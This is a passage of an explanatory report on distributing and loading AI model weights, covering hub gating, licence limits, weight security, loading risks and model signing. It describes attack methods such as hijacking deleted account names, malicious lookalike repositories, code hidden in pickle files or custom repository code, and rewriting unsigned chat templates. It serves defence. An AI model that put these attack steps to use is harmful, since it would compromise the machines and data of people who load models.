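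| Kaggle | anyone with an account | nothing for most models; log in and accept terms for some | named collaborators |
| NVIDIA NGC | NVIDIA and its partners | nothing for some models; an account or paid subscription for others | a registry for each organisation |
| Ollama | anyone with an account | nothing | private models on paid plans |
| SageMaker JumpStart | Amazon selects the models | have a cloud account; accept a licence for some models | a private catalogue for the organisation |

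Because a cloud provider bills its customers, it has much more information about them than a public hub has about people who download ungated models. Customers can also log what their own staff do with a model.

Hugging Face can also block visitors from the European Union, but only for gated models. It determines location by IP address (the network address of the user's connection). Cloud catalogues offer some models only in certain data-centre regions. This limits where a model runs but not necessarily who uses it, because a customer in Paris can rent a machine in Virginia.

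A publisher that uses several outlets needs the same limits on all of them, because people will go to the one with the fewest checks. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model, through Hugging Face and the catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What hubs agree to host

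A hub can also refuse to host a model. Hugging Face's content policy bans illegal content and sexual material involving minors, and requires uploaders to reduce the risks of what they publish, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Copyright owners can ask for a model's removal.

Applying such rules to models is difficult. As Gorwa and Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a model can contain objectionable content and is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model's output depends on the prompt, and the same capability may help both a burglar and a bank's security team. The clearest cases are models with an obviously offensive purpose. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, whose maker had trained it on posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan.

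Hugging Face evidently tolerates models without refusals, since 10a Labs found thousands of them there, many labelled as such in their names. If Hugging Face decided to remove them, it could start with the three accounts that made 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs calls this group of redistributors the narrowest point in the supply chain. But closing one of the three accounts would mostly remove ordinary models, because only 364 of the more than 26,000 models it had published were uncensored copies.

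### Regional and commercial limits in licences

A licence can contain limits that no hub can check. The table separates violations that software can block from those the publisher would have to take to court.

| Licence term | What software can block | What is left to a court |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4: no rights to the multimodal models for people living in the EU or companies based there | downloads from EU addresses | use by an EU company that got the files another way |
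| Hunyuan Image 3.0: the licence does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea | EU addresses; for the other two, requests that a reviewer rejects | any use there after the download |
| Llama 4: no use in operating critical infrastructure | nothing | everything |
| Kimi K3: large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | nothing | everything |

The first row comes from Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and concerns models that process images as well as text. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains who must follow the restriction. An engineer who lives in Berlin and works for a Canadian company may use the model at work but not for a private project. The company may sell a product containing the model to EU customers. Staff in the company's own EU offices may help develop or distribute that product, but its separately incorporated German subsidiary may not.

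A block based on IP addresses would give the wrong result in several of these cases. It would stop the engineer in Berlin, who has a licence through their employer, and admit a French company that downloads the files through a server in the United States. Meta released Llama 3.2 with the same exclusion, and Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that its multimodal models had such a block on Hugging Face at the time.

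Some of the newest models have fewer regional limits. Tencent (2025) excluded three jurisdictions from the licence of its image model, Hunyuan Image 3.0. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the April 2026 preview of Tencent's language model Hy3 also had geographical restrictions, that these hindered adoption, and that the full version dropped them. Tencent (2026) now offers Hy3 to developers worldwide under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta chose the same licence for its smaller model Muse Glimmer in August. These examples come from only two companies, and the older licences still apply to the older models.

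Limits on use are even harder to enforce than limits on location. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help run a city's power grid, which the terms forbid. But Meta states that it cannot see what users type into a downloaded model or what the model outputs. It would have to learn about the prohibited use from a whistleblower, a customer or the electric company's advertising.

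Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which no person wrote. Someone who got the files from a colleague may never have agreed to any terms, so a claim for breach of contract could fail. Catalogue operators tend to leave licence compliance to the customer. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licences of the models the company offers and makes customers responsible for following them.

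Kimi K3's licence has a better chance of working because its main restriction applies to large companies that operate in public. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, with one main exception. A business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. The limit covers all of the group's revenue, not only revenue from K3, so a hosting start-up with $1 million in sales would need an agreement if its parent company took in $30 million.

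The exceptions are fairly generous. A company of any size can run K3 for its own staff, or build it into a product with specific features, without the agreement. A company that only passes requests on to another host doesn't need one either. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". According to Willison (2026), the licence for K2, the previous model, already included this display condition, but the hosting clause is new.

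Interconnected, a newsletter, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The low threshold is probably deliberate, since most of the revenue from a 1.56 TB model comes from hosting it. Moonshot has already signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud platforms, according to Outlook Business. A large American host that ignored the clause would be easy to identify and worth suing, unlike an anonymous user who breaks an acceptable-use policy.

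### How people get around a gate

The best-known failure of download controls is the LLaMA leak of 2023. On 24 February Meta announced four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use, reviewing each application. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network. The four models together came to about 235 GB, small enough to fit on a cheap hard drive.

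Meta had reviewed the applicants for the first LLaMA, but one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to leak the weights. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the files or helped people download them, but this had no effect on the peer-to-peer copies. Within about ten days of the leak, a programmer had released llama.cpp, which could run the smaller models on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most commercial use, though people still had to request access through a form.

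Most ungated copies today don't depend on a leak, because the model's licence allows them. Meta requires people who redistribute Llama to include the licence and an attribution notice, but doesn't require them to gate downloads. In one of its official examples, a developer offers Llama 3.2 in an online library, and the only condition mentioned is the notice. The OSAI Index lists Llama 4 as available from Ollama, where users can download models without an account.

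Meta warns that its review of an access request on Hugging Face can take a few days. In a forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to several Llama models asked how to speed things up. Another user suggested looking for an ungated version, such as those from Unsloth, a company that makes training software. Anyone can download these versions without Meta's approval, including people Meta would have refused.

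*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that retrained versions and direct copies of a model don't have to keep the original's access controls.

Nobody seems to have counted the ungated copies of gated models. The closest measurement is by 10a Labs. In its data, 57% of uncensored repositories derive from Western models, and Llama accounts for about half of the Western ones with a known base. That suggests roughly 3,000 repositories with altered Llama weights, although Meta gates its own repositories. 10a Labs didn't record how many of the 3,000 are gated, and it didn't look for unaltered copies. Hugging Face could count exact copies quite easily, since its Xet storage system keeps only one copy of identical chunks and has to track which files use them. Conversions to another format would be harder to find.

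An access token also works for anyone who holds it. Users may share one as a routine step in running a model in the cloud. Exoscale, a European provider, asks for the token of one user with access to the gated repository, downloads the files, and then uses its own stored copy. That copy keeps working even if the publisher later removes the user's access. A thief who finds a token in published code can download the same files, and the hub's records will attribute the download to the token's owner.

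Using a false identity is even easier. If approval is automatic, a new email address is enough. Manual review catches careless applicants, but a reviewer who sees only a name, an employer and a country can't tell a real researcher from someone who copied their details from a university web page. Checking passports or calling employers would work better but would turn away many legitimate users. Such checks hardly make sense for a model with a million downloads, though they do for one shared with twenty partners.

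*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* suggests changing the weights slightly for each recipient so that an unauthorised copy could be traced to its source. That might have identified the source of the LLaMA leak. But each recipient's files would have different hashes, so recipients could no longer check them against one published value, and the hub would have to store or generate a separate version for each person. Further training or compression might also erase the mark. The method therefore suits a small group of testers better than a public release.

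### Closed weights on a partner's machines

A developer sometimes has to place closed weights on machines it doesn't own, for example when a cloud provider hosts the model or a government wants to run it on a private network. Restricting downloads doesn't help in these cases, because the partner is supposed to have the files.

Encryption protects the files on the way and in storage. But ordinary chips can only calculate with decrypted weights, so an administrator with full control of the machine could copy them from memory while the model is running. Hardware-protected execution, also called confidential computing, is meant to prevent this:

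1. The partner's machine starts the approved software in a sealed part of its processor and graphics chips.
2. The chips compute a hash of that software and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and the hash, then sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, where the machine's administrator can't read them.

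If the developer later refuses to send the key, the model won't start the next time. This gives the developer back some of the control it loses with an ordinary copy.

The protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between processor and memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors and showed that this also undermined the checks on NVIDIA's protected graphics chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest host has and an outside hacker can't easily get. The developer therefore still needs a host it trusts, inspections, and a contract that covers location, staff access and deletion.

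A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose a closed model takes up 1 TB and the machines that run it may send out at most 10 Mbit/s:

1 TB × 8 ÷ 10 Mbit/s = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

The model's normal answers need far less bandwidth than the limit allows: 0.32 Mbit/s at 10,000 tokens a second and about four bytes per token. A thief would have to use the whole connection for more than a week to copy the weights, which leaves time for someone to notice. The limit does not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, or a partner who controls the network from raising it.

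In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each is defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals who look for easy targets;
- SL3: criminal syndicates and malicious insiders;
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state hackers;
- SL5: those states' highest-priority operations.

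RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them, which conflicts with sharing them. If a developer at security level 3 (SL3) sends a copy to a partner at SL2, the weights are then protected only at SL2.

Companies disclose more about their security measures than about the security level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its strongest model, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It designed them to stop criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers. That is somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which includes protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability, but these recommendations don't show what level the company has achieved.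 Both statements are over a year old, and a developer can't use either to judge how well a particular partner would protect its copy of the weights.

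## What one-click loading does on the receiving machine

Someone with permission to download a model can usually start it with one line of code or one button. This one-click integration finds the files, downloads them and runs the model, making several choices that the user never sees.

### From a name to an answer

Programmers mostly use Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a page of the library's documentation, covers most of what happens after the user gives it a name:

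1. The name has two parts, the owner's account and the model, as in "google/gemma-7b". By typing it, the user trusts that the account belongs to the people they have in mind. If the owner has moved the model to another account, the hub redirects the request automatically.
2. The library picks a revision. Unless the user names one, it takes "main", according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which normally means the newest version.
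3. It downloads any files that it doesn't already have in its cache, a folder of earlier downloads.
4. It reads the configuration and picks the matching program code from its own collection. If the configuration points to code in the repository instead, loading stops unless the user allows that code to run. The option is called trust_remote_code, and it is the only explicit question of trust in the whole process.
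5. It loads the weights, from safetensors files if there are any and otherwise from pickle files.
6. The program puts the user's text into the chat template that came with the model, and the model starts to answer. Nobody asks the user to approve the template.

Step 5 needs a lot of memory. A simple loader fills the model with random numbers and then replaces them with the trained ones, so it has to hold two copies. For 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 280 GB. Transformers can reduce this to about 140 GB by first building the model without any numbers in it. It then loads the trained numbers onto the graphics chips, uses ordinary memory for what doesn't fit, and puts any remainder on disk, which makes the model run much more slowly.

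### Ollama and the cloud button

When a user types a short name without an owner, such as "llama3.2", Ollama looks in its own registry and adds the tag "latest". It downloads a GGUF file with a template and settings, and runs the model with its built-in code. Ollama never runs a repository's Python code, so a model with a design it doesn't support won't work.

A user who gives only the short name also gets Ollama's default model size and compression. In early 2025, the command for DeepSeek-R1 started a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Many people running this model at home thought it was R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters.

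With a cloud catalogue, the user picks a model, a type of machine and a data-centre region, then presses "deploy". The provider starts a rented machine with a prepared server program, fetches the model and returns a web address for sending requests. Google's catalogue, Vertex AI Model Garden, puts a green tick beside some Hugging Face models to show that Google has checked they can be deployed there, but a customer could easily read the tick as a safety check.

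The Transformers column below follows Hugging Face's documentation from the summer of 2026. The other two columns describe how those services have usually worked, so users should check the current settings.

| | Transformers | Ollama | Cloud deploy button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | newest on "main" | "latest" at first, then the local copy until the user updates it | the provider's choice |
| File format | safetensors if available, otherwise pickle | GGUF | depends on the provider's server program |
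| Code from the repository | blocked unless the user allows it | not supported | the provider's choice |
| Whom the user trusts | the account owner | Ollama and the uploader | the provider, and often the account owner too |

Ollama has the safest defaults for custom code because it offers the least flexibility. The cloud button hides the most from the user, though Google's deployment window has an option to show the equivalent code.

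### When a name changes hands

If an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what an attacker could do with this (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*).

Researchers checked the Hugging Face models in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and found several whose authors' accounts no longer existed. In each catalogue, they chose one such model, registered the abandoned account name and uploaded their own model, which contained hidden code, under the old model's name. When the cloud service deployed the model, the code ran and gave them remote control of the machine. At Google, this was a container with limited access to anything outside it. At Microsoft, they gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint (the running service), which an attacker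 could use to try to reach the rest of the customer's cloud account. They removed the hidden code after the tests.

Simple deletion causes an error, so users may notice that the model has gone. The more dangerous case begins with a company takeover. The old organisation transfers its models to the new owner and then deletes its account, and Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names. Existing code keeps working until an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the old name. This cancels the redirect, and the same line of code fetches the attacker's model without interruption.

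Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to model names an attacker could claim. They also found models with such names on Kaggle. They don't report any real attack that used this method.

The two researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google has since scanned its catalogue daily and blocked the deployment of models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. An attacker who claims a deleted account's name within hours, before the next scan, might still avoid the block because the account would exist again. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no comparable fix at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

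GitHub has partly solved the same problem. According to its *Renaming an organization* page, it permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name in some cases, such as when people made more than 100 copies of the repository in the week before the name change. Hugging Face could apply a similar rule to popular models with little effort, but rarely used ones would stay exposed.

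It is hard to say how many models are affected. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) measured a related weakness in the small applications hosted on Hugging Face. Over 30 days in the spring of 2025, it recorded the disappearance of 5,069 applications. It also found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted application whose address an attacker could take over, a count it calls a lower bound. Deletion is evidently routine, but embedded addresses that an attacker could take over seem much rarer, at least for applications.

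### Lookalike names and moving revisions

An attacker can also register a new name that resembles a trusted one. On 7 May 2026, the top trending entry on Hugging Face was a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that its model card differed from the original only in telling users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

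The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that followed two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of victims is therefore unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Anyone who only loaded the files through Transformers, with custom code switched off, would probably not have been affected, because the attack depended on people running the script themselves.

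The right model name can still load different files on different days, because "main" is a label that moves whenever the owner uploads something. A service that restarts overnight may therefore load new weights, a new template or new code. The change is usually a harmless improvement, but someone who steals the owner's password can use the same mechanism to send their own files to everyone who loads "main".

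A single load may also mix files from two versions if someone uploads a change partway through. According to a forum answer reposted on longform.social, some of the library's file requests use the label "main" instead of the exact version it stood for when the load began. This source is weak, and the problem would be rare, but naming an exact revision easily avoids it.

### Code inside pickle files

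For years PyTorch, the library underneath most language models, loaded pickle files and ran any code in them. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that, from version 2.6, the loader would by default accept only weights and other simple data. The announcement mentions a ByteDance intern who attacked the training of a large model by planting code in its checkpoints.

The new default doesn't protect people who use old versions or programs that bypass it. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes an NVIDIA library in which loading a malicious checkpoint could give an attacker full administrator rights. *PYSEC-2026-2288* (OSV, 2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the training component of Transformers could run code from a checkpoint if the user's PyTorch was older than 2.6.

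The restricted loader can fail too. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a memory error that lets an attacker bypass it. Restricted loading is still far safer than unrestricted loading, but users have to keep the loader updated.

### Custom code in the repository

Some models need program code that Transformers doesn't include. To measure how many, Siddiq and colleagues collected the records of all models on five hubs and looked for a custom-code tag or certain file names.

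| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The shares are low on the three large hubs, but on Hugging Face 64% of the repositories with custom code were for text generation. Users of language models will therefore encounter the problem more often than the overall figure suggests.

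The researchers then worked out which of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, and kept 67,009. They searched these with three automatic tools that look for insecure code. On Hugging Face, each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories. Most warnings from one tool, Bandit, concerned a minor weakness in error handling. Another, Semgrep, mainly found unsafe loading of pickle files. A model with safetensors weights can therefore still expose the user to pickle through its own code.

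A fourth tool, which searches for known malware patterns, matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The study found a lot of careless code but no clear evidence of malware. Its results can't be used to rank the hubs reliably either, because they vary too much between tools. On OpenCSG, Bandit flagged 32% of repositories and CodeQL only 0.5%.

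Siddiq and colleagues read 612 forum posts, bug reports and proposed code changes about the trust option. The option lets a stranger's program run with the user's permissions, but some developers thought it only let the library read the model's description. Others confused it with choosing a revision. People who didn't want to run custom code, or couldn't under a public leaderboard's rules, copied the repository and edited the files by hand or altered the library itself, and then had to maintain those changes. The posts come mostly from people who had run into trouble, so they can't show how common each belief is.

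As of October 2025, none of the five hubs isolated custom code while a model loaded. PyTorch Hub asked for confirmation, and ModelScope gave a warning only after the download. Hugging Face had the most warnings, but the code examples on its model cards had none next to the trust option. A user who pastes such an example may allow custom code to run without deciding to.

Refusing permission hasn't always worked either. vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has the same option. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010*, it ran a repository's code while loading a model even if the operator had refused. The developers fixed this, but in May 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, called that fix and an earlier one incomplete. In two places, vLLM's code for the models NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 always granted permission, overriding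 the operator's setting.

### Flaws in the loaders of "safe" formats

A file that contains only data can still be unsafe to load if the program that reads it is flawed. In January 2026 Unit 42 described flaws in three libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from Apple and a Swiss university. Two of the libraries work only with safetensors, a data-only format. All three used settings supplied with the model to decide which parts of a program to start, without checking that the choice was harmless. An attacker who edited the settings could run code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model.

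NVIDIA's flaw had probably existed since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the affected format. By December 2025, Unit 42 had seen no attacks and the makers had fixed all three libraries. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on the hub rely on, nearly fifty of which use the same component for reading settings. Not all of those are vulnerable, but few users will have checked which are.

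Desktop programs for running models have had similar flaws. In 2024 the security company Wiz found that an attacker who controlled a registry could take over a server that used Ollama to download a model from that registry. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw within days.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws in tools advertised as safe. They compared the documentation of five machine-learning libraries and five hubs, then studied the source code of two tools in detail: Keras, a library for building neural networks that has a "safe mode" for loading them, and Skops, which saves models from scikit-learn, a library for more traditional statistics. They manually found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, all of which let an attacker run code.

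One of the simplest flaws was that Keras ignored safe mode, without warning, when a user loaded an old Keras file. Google's security team declined to treat this as a security flaw and told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that kind of protection. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed it. The Skops developers also fixed the three flaws in their library.

Few large language models come in either format, so these flaws matter less for them than the pickle and custom-code problems do. But the general lesson still applies: the more a file can describe, the more the loader has to check. Both tools store a description of the whole model, including which functions to call, whereas a safetensors file of plain weights leaves much less room for this kind of mistake.

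The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. They showed participants code snippets and asked how comfortable they would feel running each one, without saying that the survey was about security.

| Setting in the code | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
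| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The word "safe" seems to have had a strong effect. Almost all participants stopped worrying when the "safe" mode was on, although the researchers had just broken it three times. When shown PyTorch's unrestricted setting, which can run any code in a pickle file, 25 of the 53 participants didn't mention malicious code. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures won't hold for the whole field, but the differences are large enough that their direction is probably right.

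The survey also found that 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files, although scanners miss some attacks.

### A safer procedure

Someone who tries out well-known models at home can reasonably stop after the third step below. A company that serves customers or holds confidential data should follow all five.

1. **Pin the revision.** Copy the full identifier of one version from the repository's history and put it in the loading command. A branch or tag isn't enough, because the owner can move it. The identifier depends on the contents of the repository, including the hashes of the weight files, so an attacker who takes over the name can't reproduce it and the load fails. If the configuration takes code from a second repository, pin that one as well. The cost is that corrections no longer arrive by themselves, and someone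 has to look for new versions and test them.

2. **Use formats that hold only data.** Choose safetensors or GGUF, and set the loader to stop if it finds only pickle files. Keep the loading software up to date. Some older models exist only as pickle, so the user has to do without them or convert them on an isolated machine. Updates can also break a working setup, which is why many people put them off. Digregorio and colleagues noticed that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer, repaired ones.

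3. **Refuse custom code unless someone has reviewed it.** On Hugging Face this rules out about one model in 57, but the newest designs are more likely to be among them. The user can wait until the standard library supports the model, which may take weeks. Otherwise a programmer has to read the code, check what else it downloads, and repeat the review for every new revision. The second check is easy to forget. Bandit gave 3,803 warnings about custom code on Hugging Face that itself fetched files from the hub unsafely, typically without naming a fixed revision.

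4. **Load the model for the first time without network access or secrets.** Download the files on one machine and open them on another, preferably a virtual machine that the team can delete afterwards. It should have no passwords, access tokens or company documents, and its account should have few permissions. Block the network from outside the virtual machine. Transformers has an offline setting, but malicious code can ignore it. Then run a few prompts and look for attempts to connect to the internet or to read unrelated files. This takes a few hours of work, and a very large model needs a second expensive machine. Code that waits for a certain date or for a network connection will pass the test, so the production machine should have restricted access too.

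5. **Serve the approved copy from an internal registry.** Machines should fetch the model from there by its digest and never contact the public hub. Deleted accounts, lookalikes and new uploads on the hub then can't change what the company runs. The registry takes storage and staff time, and employees have to wait for approval before they can use a new model. In the cloud, the team usually has to give up the catalogue's deploy button, upload the approved files to its own storage and set up the server itself. Old references can also survive in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, so Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching the company's code for model names as well.

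## Checking integrity and origin with hashes and signatures

Before running a downloaded model, a recipient may want to answer three questions, and each needs a different tool.

| Question | What can answer it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the published files? | a hash | getting the correct hash from someone other than the supplier of the files |
| Who published them? | a signature | knowing which key or account belongs to the publisher |
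| How did the publisher make the model? | a production record, a repeat of the last step, or a comparison of weights | an honest record, or access to the earlier model |

A valid signature from a hobbyist shows that nobody has altered the files since they were signed, but it doesn't show what the hobbyist did to the model before signing.

### Signing a whole model

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The main format for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it works with any file format and any size of model. The procedure has five steps:

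1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificate in one small separate file, which the publisher ships with the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
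5. The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file, and compares its own list with the signed one.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on one of IBM's small Granite models. The check succeeded on the signed folder and failed after the tester deleted the configuration file.

If a publisher signed every file separately instead, someone could combine last year's weights with this year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole model as one large archive would prevent that, but a machine that needs only part of the model would have to fetch and check all of it.

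The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing just the weights or the packaged program, which lets an attacker rewrite the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the entire release and checking it before each run would stop this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so because they treat templates and configuration as freely editable.

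### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

The arithmetic of a signature is reliable. The harder problem is knowing whose key it is, and OMS allows several solutions.

| Method | How the recipient knows whose signature it is | What the publisher has to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | the publisher announces the public key, for example on its website | a private key, often for years |
| Self-signed certificate | as above, because the publisher wrote the name on the certificate itself | a private key, often for years |
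| Certificate from an authority | the authority checked the name | a private key, until the certificate expires |
| Sigstore | a login service confirmed the account | the account, or the machine that signs |

Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign in the publisher's name until every recipient stops trusting that key. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, avoids such keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a training job would use it:

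1. The job, or the developer, proves its identity through a login service such as GitHub's or the company's own.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log. People can add entries to the log but can't quietly remove them.
4. The publisher ships the certificate with the model, together with proof that the log contains the entry.

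Recipients can still check the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

A company can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise, such as one made by a dishonest employee. The log doesn't block these signatures, so they can go unnoticed if nobody checks. A publisher could also sign two versions of a model and send them to different customers, so Google's argument that the log guarantees every user the same model seems too strong. Both signatures would be in the log, though, so the publisher couldn't hide them. The public log also reveals which account signed something and when. A company that wants to keep this secret can run a private copy of Sigstore.

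With Sigstore, the recipient has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature names the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under a similar-looking address, so a program that accepted any valid signature would accept an impostor's.

### Three changes to a signed model

Suppose a developer signs a model with three files. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

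| File | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1e… |
| tokenizer.json | 92c7… |
| model.safetensors | e05a… |

Three users then receive different versions of it. One gets weights with a single altered byte, another gets an extra file, and the last downloads a compressed GGUF version that a third party made.

| Check | One altered byte | One added file | Third-party GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
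| Signature on the manifest | valid | valid | valid, but for other files |
| Hashes of the listed files | fails for model.safetensors | all match | nothing to compare |
| List of files | matches | fails, one too many | fails, three missing and one new |
| Overall result | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The altered byte gives the weight file a completely different hash, say 7f31…, which the program finds doesn't match the e05a… in the manifest. The mismatch doesn't show whether a disk error or an attack changed the byte. An attacker could write 7f31… into the manifest, but then the manifest's signature would fail verification. The attacker could also sign the new manifest under their own identity, so the recipient has to specify the developer's identity when verifying the signature.

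An added file can be just as harmful. If it is named chat_template.jinja, Transformers will load it as the model's chat template, even though the three original files are intact. A program that checked only the listed files would accept this model, but OMS compares the complete lists and rejects it. IBM's instructions therefore require that nobody has added, removed or modified a file, and exempt only the .git folder and a small Git settings file. An administrator who exempts more paths to silence error messages loses the protection for those paths.

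The GGUF version fails verification even if the third party was honest, because compression changes nearly all the stored numbers and a single GGUF file replaces the three originals. The developer has never seen the new file, so the developer's signature can't cover it and the third party has to sign it.

That new signature shows who compressed the model, but not that the result is faithful to the original. As Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out, a dishonest converter can sign a sabotaged file just as validly. They propose that the converter sign a record detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. For a GGUF file it would need to contain:

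- the hash of the full-precision weights;
- the number format of every block of weights, because a label such as "Q4_K_M" leaves some of these open;
- the hash of the importance matrix, if the converter used one, together with the file itself (it holds statistics on which weights matter most, computed by running the model on sample text);
- the version of the conversion program, how the converter compiled it, and for what type of processor;
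- the tokenizer, chat template and other settings that went into the file.

### Can a stranger repeat the compression?

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a weight file. They looked for the information above in the files and model cards, and none of the 198 repositories had enough of it.

This result overstates the problem because no file could have passed the part of the test on how the conversion program was compiled. GGUF has no standard field for that information. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the repositories, and 19 model cards named the version of the program.

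In a practical trial, Liu and Tsai picked four repositories from one careful publisher, bartowski, and tried to recreate two compressed files from each. Using only the model card, they reproduced one of the eight files exactly. They then added the number format of each block, which they read from the published file, and tried different compiler settings. On ordinary x86 processors, seven of the eight matched bit for bit. The last came from an older version of the compression program that adapts itself to the processor it is compiled on, and none of their six set-ups reproduced it.

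The compiler setting matters because processors round differently. To calculate a × b + c, some round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results differ in the last digit, which occasionally makes the program choose a different scaling factor for a block of weights. The setting makes the results match across processors for most formats, without measurably reducing quality. The proposal to add it to llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

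Liu and Tsai recomputed the importance matrix with the same sample text and program version as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet compressing the model with the new values changed 141 of its 335 blocks. Publishers therefore have to supply the original matrix file.

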